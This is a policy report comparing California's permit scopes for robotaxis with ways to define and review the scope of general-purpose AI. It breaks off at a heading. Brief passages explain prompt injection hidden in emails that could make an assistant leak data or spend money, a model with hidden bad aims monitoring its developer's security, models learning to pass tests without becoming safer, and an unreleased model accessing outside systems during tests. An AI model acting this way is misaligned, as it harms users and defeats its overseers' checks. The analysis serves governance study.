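A company can operate in only part of the domain its permit allows. Waymo's permit already covered freeways in March 2025, but the company did not offer freeway rides to the general public in California until that November. Waymo, rather than the DMV, decided when to start offering those rides.

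### California's permits

The DMV decides whether automated cars can use public roads. It adopted new rules in April 2026, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises. A company now goes through three stages:

1. It tests its cars with a safety driver for at least 50,000 miles.
2. It tests them without a driver for another 50,000 miles.
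3. It applies for a deployment permit, which lets it offer the cars to the public.

The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are safe enough in their domain. It must certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside that domain. The DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk.

A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the commission leaves road safety to the DMV and concentrates on passengers. To charge for driverless rides, a company must submit a passenger safety plan covering matters such as how riders find the right car, how they call for help and what happens if someone threatens them. The commissioners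 vote on the first application. If a later change to the service materially affects the plan, CPUC staff can approve the revision.

### Changes that need an amended permit

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that require an amended deployment permit:

- a different level of automation, such as no longer needing a person who is ready to take over
- a new type of road
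- an increase of more than 15 mph in the car's maximum speed
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a listed restriction, such as one on fog or construction zones
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

The company cannot deploy the change until the DMV approves it. The company must update its safety case with data from road tests or simulation, and its cars must drive themselves for at least 25,000 test miles on public roads throughout the new domain. The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts. Covington (2026), a law firm, calls the requirement "substantial" and advises companies to allow time for it when planning technical or operational changes.

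Those miles can expose obvious problems, but they are too few to measure how often people get hurt. Suppose human drivers in a city have four injury crashes per million miles. They would average 0.1 injury crashes over 25,000 miles, so a driverless car could have several times their crash rate and still finish the test without an injury crash. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case.

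The list also omits a speed increase from 30 to 45 mph, even though it more than doubles the car's energy in a crash. A company cannot keep adding 15 mph, because the DMV measures the increase from the approved permit.

A company could put ten times as many cars on the same roads without an amended permit, just as a drug company can sell ten times as much of an approved drug. It could also install new driving software, as long as the change did not fall under one of the seven headings. Medical device makers face a stricter rule, since a significant software change can require a new clearance even if doctors use the device as before.

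The 2026 rules let the DMV limit how many cars a company runs, how fast or where they drive, or in what weather. The DMV can lift the limits once the company supplies data showing that it has fixed the problem that prompted them. Police can now send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, and the company must order its cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's request.

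The rules also open California's roads to driverless heavy trucks, which need 500,000 test miles at each stage. In August 2026 the Teamsters union sued the DMV over this part of the rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

### Waymo's expansion to San Diego and Sacramento

Waymo's first permit to test without a driver, in 2018, covered Mountain View and three neighbouring towns, according to Route Fifty's *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (2018). By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in Los Angeles and much of the San Francisco Bay Area. On 21 November 2025, before the 25,000-mile requirement existed, the California DMV let it add San Diego, Sacramento and many other places, along with a new vehicle called the Ojai.

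Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to carry paying passengers there. Waymo filed an updated passenger safety plan on 28 January 2026. Supporters sent 29 responses, including some from business associations, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and groups for blind people.

San Diego's public transport agency and its taxicab committee objected. The agency feared that stalled robotaxis would block buses and trolleys, and pointed to a power cut in San Francisco the previous month. Both said Waymo would harm the taxi trade, and both wanted local governments to have a say. Waymo (2026) replied that neither had found fault with its safety plan, and that the commission had already refused to give cities a veto because vetoes would create a "patchwork of local regulations".

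CPUC staff agreed that the objections were out of scope. The commission's rules allow protests on grounds such as a legal violation or a material error in the data, but not over a policy the commission has already settled. Staff did ask Waymo in May how it kept children from riding alone and how it protected riders during major disruptions, which overlapped with the transport agency's concern. They accepted its answers and approved the expansion on 14 August. Waymo could then operate in 18 counties, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*.

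Earlier expansions had gone much the same way. The CPUC (2024) approved service in Los Angeles over protests from four local public bodies and a taxi workers' group, and the commissioners later upheld that decision. Nobody protested when the CPUC (2025) approved service in San José.

Dividing the work between two agencies lets each focus on its own area of expertise. But almost nine months passed between the two approvals in 2025 and 2026, during which Waymo found serious faults in how its cars handled floods and freeway construction. The second agency's staff, deciding in August 2026, could not reconsider whether the cars drove safely, because that was the DMV's job. The DMV could have restricted the permit, but the process did not require it to conduct another review before the expansion took effect.

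### Waymo's crash record

In 2025, Waymo researchers compared the company's crash record over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with that of human drivers. They used police crash reports and traffic data to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar local streets. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. Estimates of aircraft engine shutdown rates are uncertain for the same reason.

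The comparison has some weaknesses. The company analysed its own record. Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, so the researchers had to estimate how many went unreported. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so an alert person in a new car would be harder to beat.

These objections probably do not explain the whole gap. If the true human rate were a third lower than Waymo's estimate, the reduction would still be about 78%, down from 85%. The evidence is fairly strong that Waymo's cars cause less harm per mile than the average driver on ordinary city streets.

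The evidence is much weaker for other conditions. Waymo told the CPUC that its technology was "highly transferable to new environments" and that it tests its cars in each new area before removing the driver. Much of what a car learns in one city should help in another, since pedestrians and traffic lights are similar. But Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, while its permit also covered freeways.

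#### Floods and freeways

In May 2026 Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars drove into flooded areas, as SFist (2026) reported. It had recalled its cars over the same problem two weeks earlier. Waymo's years of driving in Phoenix and San Francisco had not prepared its cars well enough for southern storms.

That week Waymo also stopped using freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Carrier Management (2026) quoted the company as saying it expected to resume soon. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reported 13 incidents involving closed construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. Waymo's safety committee had started reviewing six of them on 20 April, about a month before the suspension.

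Waymo then recalled 3,871 cars. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second fault is a conflict between two protective behaviours, and testing either one alone might miss it.

In November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. The DMV said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety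 Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem, and that it was still working on a fix.

The permit specified types of road, so the DMV could remove freeways from it and leave the rest of the service running. The FAA similarly shortened the permitted diversion time for some Boeing 787s.

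### The Cruise suspension

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC approved Waymo's first paid driverless service and let Cruise expand its own in San Francisco. Six days later, city agencies asked the CPUC to put both approvals on hold. The DMV soon asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is normally a safeguard, but here it added to her injuries.

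Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said Cruise had shown them video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that a poor internet connection might have kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff had not told them about the dragging.

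On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. The CPUC put the August expansion on hold the next month. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report, and in December General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

The DMV acted within about three weeks of the collision, far faster than prosecutors acted over Acclarent's sinus balloon. It could act this quickly because Cruise needed a permit to keep driving. But its initial understanding of the crash depended on what Cruise chose to tell it. The 2026 rules require companies to report more data on system failures, hard braking and stalled vehicles. This gives the DMV more to check, although the companies still supply the reports.

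### Other states and the federal government

California's rules are more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states, according to Carrier Atlas. Arizona relies largely on a company's own written statement that its cars can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if something fails. For years, Texas required no special state permit for driverless cars. A 2025 law created a state authorisation for commercial services, but companies can get it mainly by making similar statements, without the test miles or safety case that California requires.

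Lighter rules let companies start sooner and gain experience that may make their cars safer everywhere. California's process also did not prevent the freeway incidents. Its main advantage in that case was letting the DMV restrict the permit afterwards.

The federal government does not issue permits for particular cities, roads or weather. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and press for recalls once the vehicles are in use. The agency does not normally test a fix before the manufacturer releases it.

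A fix can reach thousands of cars before anyone outside the company knows whether it works. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and said the whole fleet had been running the corrected version since 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025.

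## Defining the operating scope of general-purpose AI

A drug's label lists the diseases it treats, and a driverless car's permit specifies on which roads, how fast and in what weather it may drive. General-purpose AI, meaning a model that can perform many kinds of task and has no single stated use, lacks an obvious equivalent. The same model can draft a will, fix a computer program and tutor a child, and users keep finding tasks that its developer never planned for. One release can also run inside thousands of products made by other companies, each with its own customers and safeguards.

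*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario for a general-purpose model individually. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what the model can do also depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A regulator therefore has to decide what it is approving before it can set the limits of the approval.

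### Models, products, uses and companies

A regulator could approve models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a practical reason to do so. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, correlates strongly with the model's capabilities and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A threshold based on it also spares small developers, who can't afford the largest training runs.

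Compute has become a worse guide to a model's abilities as developers have found other ways to improve models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better with more time to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at maths and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that developers were also updating models almost weekly after release, so a regulator would have to decide which updates produced a new model.

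Approving products would bring the decision closer to where harm happens. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) define a model as its architecture and trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They define a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. In a Chinese case they describe, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the maker of the underlying model because components the developers had added led the model to produce the material.

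A review of one product can miss a flaw shared by every product built on the same model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used in training. The regulator let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures for users, although some of that data may have remained in the model.

Approving uses is closest to how drug regulators work. It lets a regulator ask for more evidence about medical advice than about birthday poems, and leaves developers free to experiment. But the list of uses is hard to write. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definition of a "decision" was so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides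 who sees the advert. Another problem is that users can do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

#### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. They compare these companies to banks because failings at either can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

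Under this system, a developer would report new capabilities and dangerous tendencies at regular intervals. It would also report any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product. The rules could also cover matters that have little to do with any one model, such as theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee. The United States may adopt a company-level scheme. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all leading developers.

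Companies might try to avoid the spending threshold by splitting themselves up, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities could spread to smaller developers. Controlling wider use would also require someone to define a "major decision", which probably means describing what a product can do and who can use it.

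A regulator can apply rules to the developer, the product and the model at the same time, much as the FAA approves both the aircraft design and the airline under ETOPS. It could hold the developer responsible, set a scope for each product, and count users across all the products that share a model.

### Seven measurable dimensions

A scope statement for an AI product could use dimensions that someone can observe without predicting every task. The expansions in this table are illustrative.

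| Dimension | How to measure it | What might count as an expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Active users, countries, age groups | Doubling the number of users, or admitting children |
| Tools and permissions | List of tools, linked accounts and spending limits | Gaining the power to send, delete or pay |
| Unsupervised work | Minutes and actions between human checks | Longest runs growing from ten minutes to two hours |
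| Subject areas | Share of sampled requests in each area | Medical questions rising from 1% of use to 10% |
| Safeguards | List of active protections, with tested failure rates | Letting users switch off approval of each action |
| Memory and learning | What the system stores and how often its parameters change | Keeping information between sessions, or learning from users |
| Use in the developer's own research | Share of code, experiments and training decisions that the model handles | Moving from suggesting experiments to running them |

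Developers already collect much of this information. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examines how people use agents, which are AI systems with tools for taking actions. It reports how long Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. For the longest one in a thousand runs, the time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

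The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users were also choosing to give the agent more freedom. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Access, unsupervised work and a safeguard therefore all changed substantially, and users caused much of the change.

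Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than newer users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they may have kept control by watching its work instead of approving each step.

Measuring how a model is used is harder when other companies build the product. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls, single actions such as running code or sending a message, that customers' software had made through its public interface. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic could not reliably connect separate calls into one piece of work, tell whether a financial trade was real or a test, or see whether somebody checked the result later. The company that builds the product would have to supply those facts.

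Use inside the developer's own research needs a separate entry because it can grow without any customers, so a count of outside users would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer using a model with hidden bad aims to build new models or monitor the company's security. A failure in that work could spread to everything the company makes.

### An email assistant

Suppose a company has approval for an assistant that drafts email for 10,000 people. The company now wants the assistant to send email and spend money on behalf of 10 million people.

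| Dimension | Approved scope | Proposed scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Up to 10,000 adults at invited workplaces | Up to 10 million members of the public |
| Tools and permissions | Read one mailbox and write drafts | Also send mail and spend up to $200 a month |
| Unsupervised work | None, since the user sends every message | Up to a day between checks |
| Subject areas | Routine business mail | Personal mail of all kinds, and shopping |
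| Safeguards | User reads each draft | Automatic filter on messages, with user approval for purchases over $50 |
| Memory and learning | Nothing kept between sessions | Remembers contacts and preferences |
| Use in the developer's own research | None | None |

The company might argue that its new filter makes the assistant safer than before. Suppose the assistant drafts ten messages a day for each user, and one draft in 10,000 contains a harmful mistake, such as confidential information addressed to the wrong person. Under the approved scope, the assistant handles 100,000 messages a day and users catch 90% of these mistakes, so about one harmful message goes out each day. The filter catches 99%, so the share of mistakes that get through is a tenth of what it was. But the assistant now handles 100 million messages a day, so about 100 harmful ones go out.

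Harm per message has fallen by 90%, but use has grown a thousandfold.

This calculation also leaves out new kinds of harm. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material an AI system will read. A hidden instruction in an email to reveal a bank statement could at worst make the drafting assistant produce a strange draft, which the user would probably notice. Once the assistant can send mail and make purchases, the same kind of attack could leak the statement or spend the user's money. An attack that works on one account may work on millions, much as a single maintenance error can stop several aircraft engines. The original 10,000 users would provide little evidence about this risk, because their assistant never had those powers and attackers had less reason to target it.

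Some of the old evidence would still be useful, such as data on how well the assistant writes routine business mail. The scope statement also makes it easy to separate the requests. The company could ask to offer drafting to more people, since its existing data are fairly relevant to that change. It could then apply to add payments once it has tested them.

### The scope of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues give an early account of how a developer could write such limits into a safety case, the kind of structured argument that California now requires for driverless cars. They recommend that the scope include:

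- a detailed specification of the system and how the developer intends to deploy it
- which changes the case already covers and which need an updated case
- any time limit, assumption or excluded use

Their examples of relevant changes include further training and "expanding access", so they recognise that a larger audience may call for new evidence.

They also sketch a case for an imaginary model. Anyone with a free online account can use it, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer allows for a year of improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for extra training equal to about 10% of the original compute. Beyond those allowances, it has to prepare a new case. Because these triggers concern what the model can do, and anyone can open an account, the developer could go from one million users to 100 million without leaving the scope. The sketch is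 only an illustration, but it shows how easily a scope statement can omit growth in the number of users.

Buhl and colleagues accept that as models become more capable, developers may have to write cases for specific applications instead of general release. They would still like the scope to be as broad as the evidence allows, because broader use brings more benefits.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) objects that safety cases for the most advanced models mostly consider dangerous capabilities in isolation from any particular setting. It proposes making that analysis one part of a larger case that also covers the surrounding software, equipment and people. In one example, an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer would have to show how its training of the model relates to a clinical danger,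 such as giving a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the focus on the moment of release. Aerospace engineers gain confidence in an engine from the decisions they make throughout its design, as well as from testing it before it enters service. Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the system. Buhl and colleagues had already briefly recommended something similar. Starting earlier would also cover the period when a developer uses a model in its own research but has not yet released it.

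### Learning after release

A safety case can also go out of date because the model changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malicious software, but after it goes on sale, it keeps adjusting its parameters in response to its users.

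Some of those users are security researchers, and CodeBot learns from them how to exploit software flaws. Others object, often with good reason, when it refuses a request, so it gradually learns to refuse less. The evaluators' report now describes an earlier version of CodeBot, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to make it less safe. Its skills and its safety training are also stored in the same parameters.

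The Initiative distinguishes this kind of learning from memory, in which the system looks up stored notes without changing its parameters. A company can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from a model's parameters. Memory still belongs in a scope statement because an email assistant that has stored the note "always pay this supplier" will behave differently from the one evaluators tested, even if the underlying model is identical.

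According to the Initiative, the most advanced models did not yet learn from their users in this way at scale in January 2026. Ordinary updates cause a milder version of the same problem. Each one replaces the model that evaluators tested, but the developer can test the update before releasing it.

The Initiative proposes limiting how far a model may drift from its evaluated state before it needs a new evaluation. Each check has to compare the model with the version that evaluators tested. Suppose a model initially refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and that figure falls by 0.2 percentage points a week. A weekly check that allows a half-point difference from the previous week would never detect a problem, but after a year the model would refuse only about 89%. The FDA guards against the same problem by telling device makers to compare each new version with the last one it cleared.

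A model that learns from everything it encounters may also learn from frequent tests, and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

### Usage policies

A developer's usage policy is the nearest thing general-purpose AI has to a drug label. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains prohibitions that apply to everyone, requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for particular cases such as chatbots, products for children and agents. The company's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds examples, including a ban on using agents to track people's online activity without notice or consent. According to Neowin, the high-risk requirements, such as human oversight of legal, financial and employment uses, apply only when the output goes to consumers.

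A drug label lists uses for which a company has produced evidence. An AI usage policy mainly lists forbidden uses and leaves the rest open, so nobody has to show that a permitted use is safe or works well. Its categories also distinguish uses by kind and rarely by quantity.

A usage policy is stricter than a drug label in that it binds the user. Doctors can prescribe drugs off-label, but an AI company that runs its model on its own computers can stop a customer who breaks the rules. Anthropic monitors use and can slow, block or end a customer's access, according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

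However, the company also writes the rules and can change them. In 2025 Anthropic replaced a broad ban on political content with narrower limits on deceptive or disruptive uses. Neowin reports that users had complained that the old rules got in the way of legitimate research and writing. The complaint was reasonable and the new rule may well be better, but the company widened the permitted scope on its own judgement.

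#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments can press much harder than ordinary users. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* describes how the US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or killing without human involvement. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk.

On 27 August 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or bar military contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

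Anthropic had also brought a separate case, which Fortune's *Judge* (2026) describes as narrower, in the federal appeals court in Washington. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court upheld the label in September, with one judge dissenting, and that Anthropic was considering its options.

The Pentagon has a serious argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide what lawful military work to do. But a supplier may know more about what its model cannot do reliably. Either way, a limit that exists only in a company's terms lasts only as long as the company can keep defending it, and a customer who dislikes it can look for a developer with looser terms.

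### Vague limits and split products

A written scope for general-purpose AI may be too vague to enforce or too easy to get around. A scope of "help with writing" could cover a birthday card, a contract or a fraudulent invoice. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game categories and thresholds, and that there is no standard way to draw boundaries around systems with parts from several suppliers. A company could stay under a user threshold by launching ten email assistants with a million users each, or split a task so that one agent prepares payments and another makes them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a more dangerous combination, in which a highly capable agent lacks secret information about biological weapons but can work with a weaker model that has it.

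A regulator may be able to limit a general-purpose system's scope without describing every use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. The number of users, the amount a system can spend and the minutes between checks are much easier to measure than kinds of writing, and limits on them apply whatever the user asks for. The ETOPS limit on diversion time works similarly. If a developer split a system into smaller parts to stay under these limits, a regulator could add up the users of all products that share a model and treat agents that work together as one system.

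This reply is convincing for access and permissions but weaker for subject areas, where the figures depend on samples and often on another AI model's classifications. Faster models can also do more within the same time limit, so a regulator would need to count actions as well as minutes. Limits on scale offer little protection against some dangers, such as a model that could help one of its 10,000 permitted users make a biological weapon.

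Counting is usually impossible once a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download. Ball notes that the developer often cannot monitor how people use the model, and that users can remove its safeguards, frequently with little computing power. A realistic scope statement for such a release would have to assume any user, any tool and no safeguards from the first day.

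## Which AI rules require a new assessment when use expands

In December 2026, the main rules for widely used AI models came from EU law, a California law, developers' own safety policies and a voluntary agreement with the White House. A New York law was due to take effect in January 2027. Most of these rules call for a new assessment when a model becomes more capable. Several also call for one when a model is given new tools or purposes, but few do when the number of users grows.

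### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Before selling a system for such a use, its provider, usually the developer, must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

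Under the EU AI Act, the provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider gives in its instructions and sales material. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants needs a new assessment if it starts selling the software for deciding which employees to dismiss, but not if ten times as many employers buy it to rank applicants.

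Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider described them in the first assessment. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work similarly. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

The Act also covers customers who use a system for a new purpose. An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with a duty to assess it, whereas a doctor who prescribes a drug off-label has no such duty.

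One provision does refer to the amount of use. Before they first use a high-risk system, public bodies and some private companies, such as banks that use AI to score borrowers, must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how often they intend to use the system and which groups it is likely to affect. If either changes, they must update the assessment, but they can keep using the system in the meantime.

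These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, a company that widened the use of a high-risk system in December 2026 would not yet need a new conformity assessment. Most systems already on sale when the duties start will stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore sell an old system to many more customers without ever assessing it under the Act, much as a manufacturer can keep building an old aircraft design under old rules.

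### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and growth in use counts directly toward that decision. Its criteria include the number of registered users, and it presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Designation brings further duties, such as evaluating the model and reducing its risks, but does not require the developer to stop adding users until that work is finished.

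#### Modified models

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for the result. As a rough test, the company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

This test can miss important changes, because a company can often remove a model's safeguards with far less computing power than the threshold. Small modifications can also accumulate, as they do in medical devices. If three companies in turn each added 30%, they could roughly double the computing power behind a model without any of them crossing the threshold.

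When the original developer modifies a model, the guidelines generally treat the result as the same model. The developer's duties continue throughout the model's lifecycle, so it has to keep its risk assessment up to date.

#### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, explains how developers can meet these duties. Under its safety chapter, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a model report explaining why the risks of releasing the model are acceptable.

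The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, serious incidents, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into other products. A large increase in users could qualify as a material change in use, although the Code sets no numerical threshold.

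If the trigger is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. For other triggers, it has a reasonable time to do so, and the model can stay in use meanwhile. Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Developers also have to run quicker checks between full assessments. The Code suggests several possible triggers for these checks, including the passage of time, more computing power and wider user access, but the developer decides how much growth in use calls for a check.

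The Code still requires risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Developers may add other measures, such as estimates of risk.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Later training counts towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training in stages.

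A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. They must also publish a safety framework that, as METR notes, describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

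The law does not define how much modification is substantial. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides, much like a device maker deciding whether a change needs a new 510(k). The transparency report must list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. But a developer that offers the same model to ten times as many people does not need a new report, because it has not released a new or modified model.

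SB 53 covers use inside the company in more detail. A large developer's framework must address the decision to use a model extensively within the company. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. No other rule described here requires developers to report regularly to the government specifically on internal use.

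New York's RAISE Act has triggers similar to those in California's law because Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed to bring the bill closer to that law before she signed it in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither law requires a state official to approve a model before release. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, though it must publish its report on time.

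### Companies' own frameworks

By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published safety policies. METR found that nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would require stronger protections. Common examples are helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. NVIDIA was an exception because its risk categories also depended on a model's intended use and level of autonomy.

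#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, required a set of safeguards for each level of model capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

A major revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 dropped the automatic pause. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it has released. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it has to explain how that model changes the analysis. Version 3.4 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) keeps the reports and includes a procedure for external review. In April 2026, the company also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, the authority to request such a review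 (Anthropic, 2026).

A regular report can cover growth in users that no single event would reveal. But the company does not have to limit growth until the next report, and millions of people may join before then.

#### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closer to an expansion review. It covers new frontier models and agents that represent a large advance in capability, including important agents used only inside the company. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as publishing its parameters or adding major features, if they mean earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply.

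An increase in users could meet that test, but the framework does not list it as an example. OpenAI's leaders make the decision after an internal safety group advises them.

The framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model with "High" capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, in the wording METR quotes. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. Once OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient, the framework sets no limit on how many people can use the model, so adding a safeguard can lead directly to permission for wide release.

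OpenAI has since written its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of California's law and the EU Code. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests. It was also preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

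#### Google DeepMind

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, requires a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first release. Later versions of that model need another if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, but the framework does not require one just because a model reaches a larger audience. If a model reaches a critical capability level, the company reviews a safety case before release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use.

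#### Why the frameworks focus on capability

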